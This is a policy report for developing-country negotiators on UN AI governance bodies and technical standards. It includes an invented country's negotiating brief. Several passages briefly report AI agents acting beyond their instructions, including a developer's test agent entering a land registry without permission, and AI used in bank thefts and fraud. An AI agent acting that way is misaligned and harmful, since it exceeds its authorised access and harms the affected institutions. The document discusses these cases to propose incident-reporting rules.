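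Of these assets, skilled people are the least useful as a bargaining threat, because they can leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers migrate abroad. There is no well-known case of a country winning a clause by withholding its engineers. Skilled people are useful because they can read drafts and write amendments.

Cooperation against crime is an easily overlooked thing to offer allies. A country that can trace a payment within hours can offer that help in exchange for early warnings and training. INTERPOL found that criminals based in Africa were using AI to write convincing emails that defrauded victims in Europe and North America. Four operations it coordinated led to more than 1,500 arrests and recovered over $100 million. Britain's Foreign Office funds the African programme behind INTERPOL's assessment, so at least one rich country is willing to pay for this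 help.

In these cases, governments succeeded because each could withhold, on its own, something the other side could not replace quickly. Most LMICs have few such assets, which is the main reason to look for allies.

### Regional positions compared

The five main regional and cross-regional texts are all soft law. They differ in who endorsed them and in how much of their wording a negotiator could copy into a draft.

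| Text | Who stands behind it | What it offers a negotiator | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | The Union's Executive Council, for a body of 55 members | An agreed list of African risks and needs | No duty to follow it in negotiations |
| Africa Declaration, April 2025 | 49 of the 55 members | Wide political support, and a proposed $60 billion fund | The fund is a proposal, not money in hand |
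| ASEAN guide, February 2024 | The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, then ten members | Seven principles, case studies and templates for assessing risk | Advice that organisations and governments may ignore |
| Santiago Declaration, October 2023 | Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean | A shared human rights position based on UNESCO's ten principles | No ranking or classification of risks |
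| BRICS statement, July 2025 | Leaders of a group that includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa | Support for a central UN role, national digital sovereignty and fairer access to technology | General wording, and members with very different AI industries |

The African strategy is the broadest of the regional texts. Its five areas include infrastructure, skills, industry and international cooperation as well as risk. A delegate can learn from it what African governments care about, but won't find a clause on, say, reporting an incident. The Southeast Asian guide is much more practical. It sorts systems into three levels by how much human control they need, and a company could use its templates immediately. But it mainly covers how to deploy AI responsibly, so it is little help in deciding what to demand of a foreign developer.

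Latin American governments instead built on an existing global text. Their declaration adopts all of UNESCO's principles, which makes it easier to defend to countries outside the region. A working group led by Chile proposed a permanent intergovernmental council on AI for the region, and ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024. A council with a secretariat could turn the principles into joint amendments, which the declaration alone can't do.

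The Pacific islands had no regional AI framework in mid-2025, although their ministers had agreed on a broader declaration on digital development in 2023. Okolo and Raji recommend that small states like these work on AI together. For a government with two or three officials on the subject, sharing the work may matter more than agreeing on every principle.

Research ICT Africa argues that African states will keep negotiating one by one with the large regulatory powers unless they have a binding common framework with the continental strategy as its baseline. That is plausible, but a binding framework could take years, and the review of the Global Digital Compact is due in September 2027. African ambassadors could agree on a joint set of amendments within months, without a treaty, although nothing would stop a state from abandoning it for a better private offer.

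### What a bloc gains and loses

Large groups of countries have an advantage in UN votes. A simple majority of the 193 members is 97. Africa has 54 votes, so it needs 43 more if every country votes. The G77 is large enough to reach even a two-thirds majority if all its members vote together.

Members of a bloc such as the G77 and China or BRICS rarely want exactly the same thing, because a few of them sell the technology that the rest buy or rent. They can all support "fair access to technology", but they would probably disagree about whether a supplier must give notice before cutting off a customer. Agreeing on a response to the autumn attacks would be harder. A Latin American foreign ministry on the target list might want a statement about state-backed intrusions, but neither bloc is likely to agree on one that implicates China.

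The resulting text usually keeps the shared principle but loses the detail. This compromise is reasonable for deciding whether a forum should exist or who may sit in it, but it works badly for reporting rules, which need to specify who must report what and by when.

Most small island states belong to the G77, but for the climate negotiations they also formed the Alliance of Small Island States, whose members face the same danger from rising seas. The Alliance campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement includes that limit as a goal to pursue. The Alliance had a strong moral claim and years of scientific work to support it, so other groups may not do as well. But the method suits AI negotiations, where countries can rely on the large bloc for votes and use a smaller one to press for specific wording.

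Countries whose banks suffered similar attacks could form such a group even if they are on different continents. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, in which middle powers were stronger when they worked together. The countries could also get help with drafting. The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, sent written proposals to the co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue in April 2026 (South Centre, *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026), three months before the first meeting and while the agenda was still open.

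### An illustrative negotiating brief

Marenda is an invented African country, and all the facts and figures about it are invented too. Its brief is for the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

| Item | Instructions to the delegation |
|---|---|
| Country | Lower-middle-income, 31 million people. Member of the African Union and the G77. Builds no frontier models or quantum computers. |
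| Harm from abroad | In October 2026 attackers using AI agents took $6 million from two banks. A foreign developer's test agent also entered the land registry, and we learned of it five weeks later. |
| Main dependence | The tax office uses one foreign model through one foreign cloud provider. It can work without them for two days. Replacing them would take nine months. |
| First aim | Developers warn the affected country within 24 hours of learning that their agents have entered its systems. We may accept 72 hours if the warning includes technical details. |
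| Second aim | Suppliers and their governments give 180 days' notice before cutting off a public service, except in an emergency. We may accept 90 days. |
| Third aim | A named funder pays to train 40 incident responders by the end of 2028. We may accept 25. |
| Quantum aim | Technical help with replacing vulnerable encryption in the payment system. We may move this to a separate agreement. |
| What we offer | A police contact on duty at all hours, preservation of evidence within 12 hours of a request, and support for other members' reporting proposals. |
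| What we can give up | Our request for a new global computing fund, and our objection to safety tests before the release of open-weight models. |
| What we refuse | A ban on open-weight models, or any duty to store health records abroad. |
| What stays out | Hydropower and copper. The cabinet will negotiate these separately, and no ministry may promise them in exchange for AI services without the lead negotiator's approval. |
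| Allies | The African Group for votes. Four countries with similar bank losses for a joint draft of the first aim, to circulate by March 2027. |
| Who speaks | Our UN ambassador leads. The head of the computer emergency team attends every session and approves technical wording. The data protection commissioner comments before the cabinet signs off. |
| If talks fail | Do not block consensus over the second or third aim. If the first is missing, state our objection on the record and seek the same terms directly from the three largest developers. |

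## Taking part in the United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

Marenda's delegation is preparing for the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 will do much of the groundwork for the AI part of that review. The Scientific Panel, made up of 40 experts, reports on what researchers know about AI. The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies and campaign groups together once a year to discuss how to govern AI. Neither body can make binding rules, but in 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs must also lead talks among governments on a text for the review, which gives a small country a chance to get its own wording into the text.

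### How resolution 79/325 works

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only non-military AI and sets out this sequence:

1. The UN secretary-general publishes an open call for candidates. Governments may nominate people, and the secretary-general must give their nominations "due consideration".
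2. The secretary-general recommends 40 people, with a balance of regions and genders. At most two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the United Nations, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.
3. The General Assembly appoints the 40 for three years. They serve as individuals and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
4. The Panel publishes one summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular themes. It reviews existing research and may not tell governments which policies to adopt.
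5. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs also hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year.
6. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's president appoints its two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary.
7. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The result goes to the September 2027 review.
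8. During the review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The resolution gives them no power to inspect a model or demand documents from a developer. They also have no guaranteed budget. The UN secretariat supports them from existing resources, and the resolution only "encourages" donors to pay the travel costs of delegates from developing countries.

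Governments negotiate a new text only in the talks on common understandings. A mission with two or three officials should therefore give most of its time to those talks and use the Dialogue to prepare for them.

### Why governments have so little control over the Panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, are older bodies that do similar work. Tony Oweke, who represented the G77 in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with both in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

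| | Climate (IPCC) | Biodiversity (IPBES) | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Governments help to | Governments help to | The Panel, within its mandate |
| Who approves the summary for policymakers | Governments | Governments | The Panel |
| Who makes the rules of procedure | All member states, in a plenary | All member states, in a plenary | The resolution leaves this open |
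| Time for one assessment | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |

The AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report less than four months later, on 1 July. That speed leaves outsiders less time to check drafts, and Oweke notes that the short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

Government approval is slow, and Oweke writes that it has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a finding can't easily disown it later. No government has approved anything in the AI Panel's report, so if a delegate quotes it, other delegates may reply that it binds nobody and that their governments never accepted it.

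By Oweke's account, the G77 wanted somewhat more control, asking for a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance, and for a greater role in nominating experts. Richer states strongly opposed any channel governments might use to influence the Panel, and they largely prevailed. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate said on behalf of the G77 that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its core priorities, including capacity-building (training, equipment and stronger institutions). The European Union said it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

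The lack of a government channel may have hurt the G77 less than it seems, because every state could have used one, and those with the most specialists would probably have used it best. Losing influence over which questions the Panel studies matters more. A ministry that needs evidence on AI fraud against mobile-money users, for example, has no formal way to ask the Panel for it.

Rich and poor countries agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

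Governments could not agree on the Panel's working methods, so the resolution has no rules on who reviews a draft or how members record a disagreement. Britain asked the new members to settle such questions themselves and publish the answers. Governments had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, partly because of rivalry among UN agencies, but that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO.

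### Who sits on the Panel

In the autumn of 2025, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The secretary-general's list of 40 nominees came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, and the United States requested a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

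The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the member Russia had nominated, a manager at a state-owned bank.

The other 72 member states did not vote. They must have included at least a dozen of the G77's 134 members, and probably several dozen, since European countries cast many of the 117 votes. Uruguay, speaking for the group, told the Assembly that it regretted the vote. The G77 relies on its numbers, so it needs its members to turn up, which is hard for a mission with three diplomats and several meetings on the same afternoon.

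The next table combines the nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* with the World Bank income groups that took effect in July 2026. Its "Western Europe and others" group includes Türkiye and the United States.

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members | From LMICs | From high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
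| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 17 | 23 |

Of the 17 members from LMICs, nine come from upper-middle-income countries, including two from China. The other eight come from low-income or lower-middle-income countries, such as Burkina Faso, India and Nigeria. The Western European and Others Group has 15% of the UN's member states and almost 38% of the Panel's members.

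The UN panel is still a much broader group than those that produced most of the early AI principles, which few African states had joined. Eight Africans now help write the UN's main assessment of the evidence on AI.

Nationality is only a rough guide to what members know about conditions in their home countries. Six of the 17 hold university posts in rich countries, for example at Princeton and ETH Zürich. One of the six, Tegawendé Bissyandé, is a professor in Luxembourg but also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

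### What a negotiator can take from the preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) supports several arguments that developing countries were already making. It reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. It also finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Most UN members therefore depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

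Within days of the Panel's report, the Group of 77 (2026) said in its statement at the first Dialogue that the Panel had confirmed many concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process.

The Panel's findings on AI agents may be more useful to a country like Marenda. The Panel writes that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that there is growing evidence of cases where they do not. A delegation can cite that passage when it asks developers to report runaway agents.

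The document has limits as evidence. It represents a "broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to agree with every point. It also came out before the wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, so a ministry can't use it to judge how serious that wave was. The Panel has begun to publish thematic briefs, which could fill such gaps, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

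Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. By that count, about 30 member states sent no delegation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher totals of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

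The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and others. They grouped the discussion under four headings: opportunities, capacity, safety and human rights. Their summary appeared in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
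- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

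These four points are too general to oblige anyone to do anything. None sets a deadline, specifies a sum of money or names anyone who must act. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaign groups wanted the summary to include bans on social scoring and mass biometric surveillance, but none of the points contains a ban.

The co-chairs also recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments' own statements show more clearly where they disagree.

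One dispute is over who should lead. In January the Group of 77 (2026) called for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" that would keep states' priorities central. The European Union favours a larger role for companies, researchers and campaign groups. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that an American speaker in Geneva wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner.

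Countries also split over human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk!, reports that the G77's statement did not mention them, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to them explicitly. Uruguay also delivered the G77's statement. A small mission can likewise support the bloc's text and raise what that text leaves out in a statement of its own.

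### Capacity or safety

Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The published result does not separate rich governments from poor ones, so it is not evidence that poor countries want computers while everyone else worries about danger. Submissions were also voluntary, so those who sent them are not a representative sample of any group.

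Campaigners in developing countries often want both support and more accountability from large technology companies. For example, the Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for money, capacity-building and stronger ways to hold these companies to account.

Building capacity and improving safety overlap in practice. Training 40 incident responders, Marenda's third aim, does both, and teaching a regulator's staff to test a model before a hospital buys it would too. A delegation with a proposal like this can present it under either heading and seek support from both governments and safety groups.

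In its Geneva statement, the G77 focused mainly on capacity. It asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN. It called transparency and accountability essential but proposed no specific duty for AI developers, so a country that wants such a duty will have to draft it.

### What critics want, and the organisers' case

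In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the research group Digital Futures Lab argue that many of the harms discussed in Geneva are already documented and that the missing step is action. They point out that the UN has no legal authority to turn such a discussion into enforceable commitments. They also complain that speakers and the Panel rarely identified the companies and governments responsible for the harms.

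Aneja and Gupta credit the organisers with some real changes. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and the co-chairs asked participants how to design the Dialogue. They also regret the absence of the United States, but the Interfaith Forum's account shows that an American representative did speak at the meeting, even though the United States rejects its mandate.

When the Dialogue opened, its organisers argued through ITU that national laws, technical standards and bilateral deals already govern AI, and that the countries most exposed to its effects have had the least say in them. They said the Dialogue would correct this by giving every government an equal seat, with "full standing to shape outcomes".

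The claim of an equal seat is mostly fair, except for the cost of travel. In April, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives. The claim about outcomes is weaker, because the main outcome in 2026 was a summary that two ambassadors wrote. Other governments could suggest points for it but had no text to negotiate. The talks on common understandings should give them a text to negotiate in 2027.

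Those talks are unlikely to produce the mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines that Aneja and Gupta want. The resolution doesn't define how governments are to "agree". If the co-chairs seek consensus, as is usual for such texts at the UN, the United States or any other member could block a demanding clause.

They also suggest that the Dialogue help governments with practical tools, such as standards for buying AI systems and ways to report incidents. This looks more achievable, because a ministry could put a standard purchasing clause into its next contract without waiting for all 193 UN member states to agree.

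The critics also question whether wider access to AI is a benefit. Aneja and Gupta think the UN too readily treats limited access as a deficit to fix and neglects who profits from the spread of an unreliable technology. The EJIL piece views access more favourably, as the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might deliver commitments, provided that countries can set conditions on it. That condition answers much of the objection, because a country that can test a system and refuse it is in a much better position than one that receives it free and can do neither.

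### Demands in New York, September 2026

When leaders met at the United Nations in September, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the debate's chair, Bangladesh's foreign minister Khalilur Rahman. The Reuters report *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) describes the main speeches.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that they had little part in writing. She was demanding that these countries help set the agenda as well as attend. Rahman asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable when it causes harm.

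The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the same Security Council session and urged governments to cooperate. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for developing countries to have an equal voice. President Trump dismissed concern about AI's risks as a "hoax".

The figure of 128 delegations measures attention and reveals nothing about what each wanted. In Reuters' account, the speeches from developing countries set out principles, with no specific clause for the 2027 review. That leaves room for a small mission that arrives early with usable wording. Marenda's first aim, for example, answers Rahman's question about accountability and could go in as this sentence:

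> If a developer learns that its AI agent has entered a computer system in another country without permission, the developer should inform that country's computer emergency team within 24 hours.

The sentence fits the resolution, which lists transparency, accountability and human oversight among the Dialogue's subjects, so opponents would find it hard to rule out of order. "Should" is the right verb because common understandings will not be legally binding. A proposal about state-backed hacking would be easier to exclude, since a government could claim it concerned military AI.

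### A work plan for a small mission

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Both countries are high-income, although Saint Kitts and Nevis belongs to the G77 and is the developing-country co-chair. An LMIC therefore cannot assume that either co-chair knows its problems first-hand.

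The resolution sets no dates for the talks on common understandings, and in mid-November the co-chairs were still planning the months ahead. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommended using the time between the two Dialogues to consolidate points of agreement and prepare more structured proposals. The plan below applies this advice to a mission with an ambassador and two other diplomats. Its dates before May are suggestions.

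| When | What to do | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 December 2026 | Name one lead official and one substitute. Ask both co-chairs' missions for the timetable of the talks. | The co-chairs are still designing the process. |
| By 15 January 2027 | Cut the national brief to one page, with two aims in exact wording. Have the computer emergency team at home check it. | Rwanda takes over as chair of the G77 in January, and a new chair is easier to influence before the group has settled its position. |
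| By 12 February | Meet Rwanda's mission and three or four countries with the same problem. Agree on who will draft. | The allies' ministries need time to approve a joint text. |
| By 5 March | Send the joint text to the co-chairs and to the G77. | It can then influence the first draft. |
| By 25 March | Offer a minister as co-chair of a thematic session. Ask donors to pay for one specialist's trip. | In 2026 the final deadline for such offers fell 39 days before the Dialogue. The same gap would give this date. |
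| 26 April to 2 May | Read the Panel's new report and add its findings to the speaking notes. | The 2026 report came out only five days before the Dialogue. |
| 3–4 May | Deliver a short national statement that includes the proposed wording. Send the specialist to the session on safety. | Ministers and developers will be in the same building. |
| May to August | Attend every round of talks. After each new draft, record which of the proposed words remain. | The talks may start before the Dialogue and could run until the review. |
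| Late August | Send the minister the latest text, with advice on what to accept and what to oppose. | The cabinet needs time to decide before the review. |
| September 2027 | Defend the surviving wording, and take a position on the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. | The Assembly may renew, change or end both. |

Judging by the rules that the United Nations published for 2026, an offer to co-chair a session has to come from a minister or another high-level representative. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a practical guide to the panel and the dialogue, warns that eligibility and registration deadlines may vary between sessions, so both need checking each time.

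Three people can't attend everything, so the mission should decide in advance what to skip. It can skip most side events, as well as general debates in which the G77 speaks for its members. It should attend the drafting sessions, because a clause is easy to delete when nobody in the room defends it.

The mission also needs instructions on renewal. The G77 could use the review to reopen its request for a link between governments and the Panel, but a demand that governments approve the Panel's findings would meet the same opposition as in 2025 and would slow the reports down. A request that governments be allowed to submit questions once a year, with the Panel publishing its reasons for choosing some and not others, has a better chance. The Panel's scientists would keep full control of the answers, and a country with no AI laboratory could still raise a problem for them to study.

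## Taking part in technical standards

Even if Marenda's sentence on runaway agents remains after the 2027 review, no developer will be legally required to follow it. A technical standard on the same subject would also be voluntary, but lawmakers and large customers often make compliance with standards a condition of sale, usually after the committee has finished writing them.

The three organisations that matter most are the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ISO and IEC. The ITU's members are governments, though companies and universities can join its technical work. ISO and IEC are private bodies whose members are national standards bodies. They run joint committees on AI (JTC 1/SC 42) and quantum technologies (JTC 3). According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and had 61 active projects. One new area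 of work is AI incident reporting, which is close to Marenda's first aim.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

Laws can refer to technical standards, as the EU AI Act does. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company following an officially recognised European standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The company may prove compliance in another way, but few small exporters would want to. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) explains that members of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC must adopt each European standard unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt ISO and IEC texts, so a clause drafted in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, may become a condition for selling in Europe.

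Procurement works faster because a bank or ministry can simply ask bidders for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added a standard for the auditors who issue these certificates. If a country has no qualified auditor, its software companies must hire one from abroad before they can bid.

Trade law limits a government's freedom to write its own technical regulations. World Trade Organization (WTO) members must base them on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. This rule covers goods, so it would apply to a medical scanner with AI inside but probably not to an online chatbot.

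Most of the standards work for quantum technologies is still to come. *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization* (Kaneko, 2026) describes three steps: laboratories agree on how to measure a device, committees turn those methods into standards, and testing bodies then certify products. A country that joins at the third step can only decide whether to accept the certificates.

### From proposal to publication

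A national standards body can join an ISO/IEC committee as a voting member, which must vote and take an active part, or as an observer, which receives the documents and may comment. Only full members of ISO can vote on its standards, and some poorer countries have a cheaper membership without a vote.

| Stage | ISO and IEC joint committees | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or partner organisation proposes a project. Two-thirds of the committee members who vote must agree, and at least five must supply an expert. | A government, company or university sends a written contribution. The study group (ITU's name for a committee) decides by consensus. |
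| Drafting | An editor and nominated experts write the text. Nobody votes. | An editor and interested delegates write the text. Nobody votes. |
| Comment | Voting members and observers send comments, and the committee looks for consensus. | Members propose changes in further contributions and at meetings. |
| Ballot | Every full member of ISO or IEC may vote, even from outside the committee. Two-thirds of the committee members who vote must approve, and at most a quarter of all votes may be against. | Most technical texts pass after four weeks if nobody raises a substantive objection. If a dispute reaches a meeting, two governments can block the text. On texts with policy or regulatory implications, one can. |
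| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard, after a second ballot if the text changed in substance. They usually charge for copies. | ITU publishes a "Recommendation", usually free of charge. |

ITU gives a small government more formal power, because nearly every LMIC is already a member and needs at most one ally to block a text. But the government still needs someone to read the draft. In 2019 Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and many developing countries adopt ITU standards as national policy. A government with no delegate in the study group could have ended up using rules written by the companies that sell the cameras.

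In ISO and IEC, a national body's vote against a draft counts only if it gives technical reasons, so a bloc of countries can't defeat a draft through numbers alone, as it might in the UN General Assembly.

Standards work is slow. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a 36-month timetable for amending its standard on AI terms, with a committee draft due in October 2025 and publication a year later. A new delegation has time to learn the subject, but an expert who changes jobs halfway through will be hard to replace.

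### Members, observers and absent countries

ISO listed 31 voting members and 16 observers on SC 42 in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 voting members and 26 observers, and the committee counted about a third of these 75 countries, or roughly 25, as developing. The World Bank classes about 130 economies as LMICs, so around 100 of them were neither voting members nor observers.

An earlier list of 41 voting members included 13 LMICs: Azerbaijan, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Uganda and Zimbabwe. If all 41 had voted on a proposal, blocking it would have taken 14 votes. Low-income countries such as Uganda were on the list while many richer ones were not, so income alone doesn't explain who joins.

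JTC 3 is newer and, judging by attendance, seems to involve fewer countries. SESEC's *Fifth IEC/ISO JTC 3 Quantum Standards Meeting Convenes in China* (2026) reports that nearly 240 experts and delegates from 21 countries and regions met in Jinan in May 2026. It names ten of the countries, and China is the only LMIC among them. Even if the other 11 were all LMICs, at most 12 LMICs took part and well over 100 did not. Attendance can understate membership, so a ministry should check the current list of voting members and observers on IEC's website before it applies.

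### Votes, drafts and chairs

A country can vote to accept or reject a text, but the editor and the convenor (who chairs the working group) have more influence over its content. The editor proposes the wording, and the convenor decides when the group has reached consensus.

LMICs hold few of these posts. SC 42's business plan lists 19 positions, from the committee's chair to the secretaries of its working groups. China and South Africa have one each, and no other LMIC has any. Ireland, with about five million people, has four. The committee's chair and manager are both American. Editing posts were similarly distributed in October 2020, when India and China each held one of the 11 listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

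The South African convenor, Avashlin Moodley, helps lead the group on natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles human language. Moodley represents ISO's committee on language and terminology in that group, so a country can reach a leading position in AI standards through another committee. India has gone further in a related field, software engineering, where it chairs the committee and runs its secretariat, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Centres of expertise*. That committee works with SC 42 on how to test AI systems.

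China led two of the 14 JTC 3 groups in Kaneko's list of June 2026, and high-income countries led the rest. *The Global Quantum Standards Landscape in 2026* (Lin, 2026) reports that the working group on the supply chain for quantum computers had 76 members from 18 countries in July. Lin, who chairs the American national committee, argues that "end-user standards adoption needs end-user input". This argument is useful for LMICs, most of which will be users of quantum technologies.

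Some of the most important choices are made before JTC 3 receives a proposal. In October 2025 the national measurement institutes of the G7 countries and Australia founded NMI-Q, which develops and compares methods for testing quantum devices. JTC 3 will draw on its results when drafting standards. Other institutes may join if the steering committee agrees unanimously, so an LMIC with a strong measurement laboratory could ask to take part in one project.

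Countries usually gain leadership roles in standards bodies by contributing written work first. Japan's economy ministry, METI, says members of JTC 3's working group on benchmarking elected a Japanese convenor in recognition of Japan's earlier contributions on measuring the performance of quantum computers. An LMIC could try the same approach on a subject it knows well. Okolo and Raji suggest working groups on how AI standards apply where internet connections are poor, including ways to store and process data with little bandwidth.

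### Programmes that pay for or train delegates

ITU's Bridging the Standardization Gap programme trains delegates from developing countries to write contributions and defend them in meetings. ITU also offers fellowships that cover some or all of the cost of attending. ISO sponsors some delegates' travel and arranges twinning, in which an experienced standards body shares a role, such as convenor, with a newer one. IEC lets developing countries that aren't members take part without a fee, though they can't vote. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* announced an introductory quantum course in several languages.

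SC 42 runs free workshops twice a year, has training modules for editors, and lets delegates attend its main meetings online, as about half of the roughly 250 participants do. At JTC 3's Copenhagen meeting, 59 of the 155 participants were remote, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 3 plenary meeting in Copenhagen 11-14 November 2025* (2025).

There is little evidence that such programmes work. SC 42 credits its outreach for a 15% rise in participating countries in one year, but it had no comparison group, and interest in AI was rising everywhere. The list of officers suggests that new members have not yet moved into leading roles. Counting the people trained or trips paid for would not show whether a programme works. A donor could learn more by counting the written proposals a country made before and after the training, and how many were included in the published text.

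Twinning looks the most promising because it gives newcomers practice doing the job. A single fellowship probably does little for a three-year project.

### What one expert costs

The table below estimates the cost of having an engineer from Marenda follow SC 42 for a year. The prices are assumptions that another country can replace with its own.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
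| Committee fee | Marenda already pays for full ISO membership, and SC 42 adds nothing | $0 |
| Working time | Half the time of an engineer who costs $30,000 a year to employ | $15,000 |
| Travel | Two meetings, each with a $1,600 flight, seven nights at $280 including meals, and $340 for visa, insurance and local transport | $7,800 |
| Calls and documents | Reliable internet access and software | $600 |
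| National committee | Four meetings with the banks, companies and ministries that would use the standards | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | **$24,600** |

Attending both meetings online would cut the total to $16,800. Travel is less than a third of the cost, so a fellowship that covers only trips leaves the employer to pay for the engineer's time, which is the largest expense. A half-time post is enough for one or two of the committee's 61 active projects.

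Taking part in ITU would cost a similar amount. The government already pays its membership contribution, so an official would pay no further fee. If the engineer worked for a university that wanted to join in its own right, ITU's published fee for universities in developing countries would add 1,987.50 Swiss francs (roughly $2,500) a year.

### Sharing an expert or adopting finished standards

Five countries could share a full-time specialist. Suppose the specialist costs $45,000 to employ and has the same budget for travel, calls and documents as Marenda's engineer. If each country also spends $1,500 of an official's time on instructions and ballots, the total is $60,900, or $12,180 per country. Each country would pay about half what its own expert would cost, and the five would share a specialist who works twice as many hours as that expert. Each country would also keep its own vote if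 its standards body is a full ISO member.

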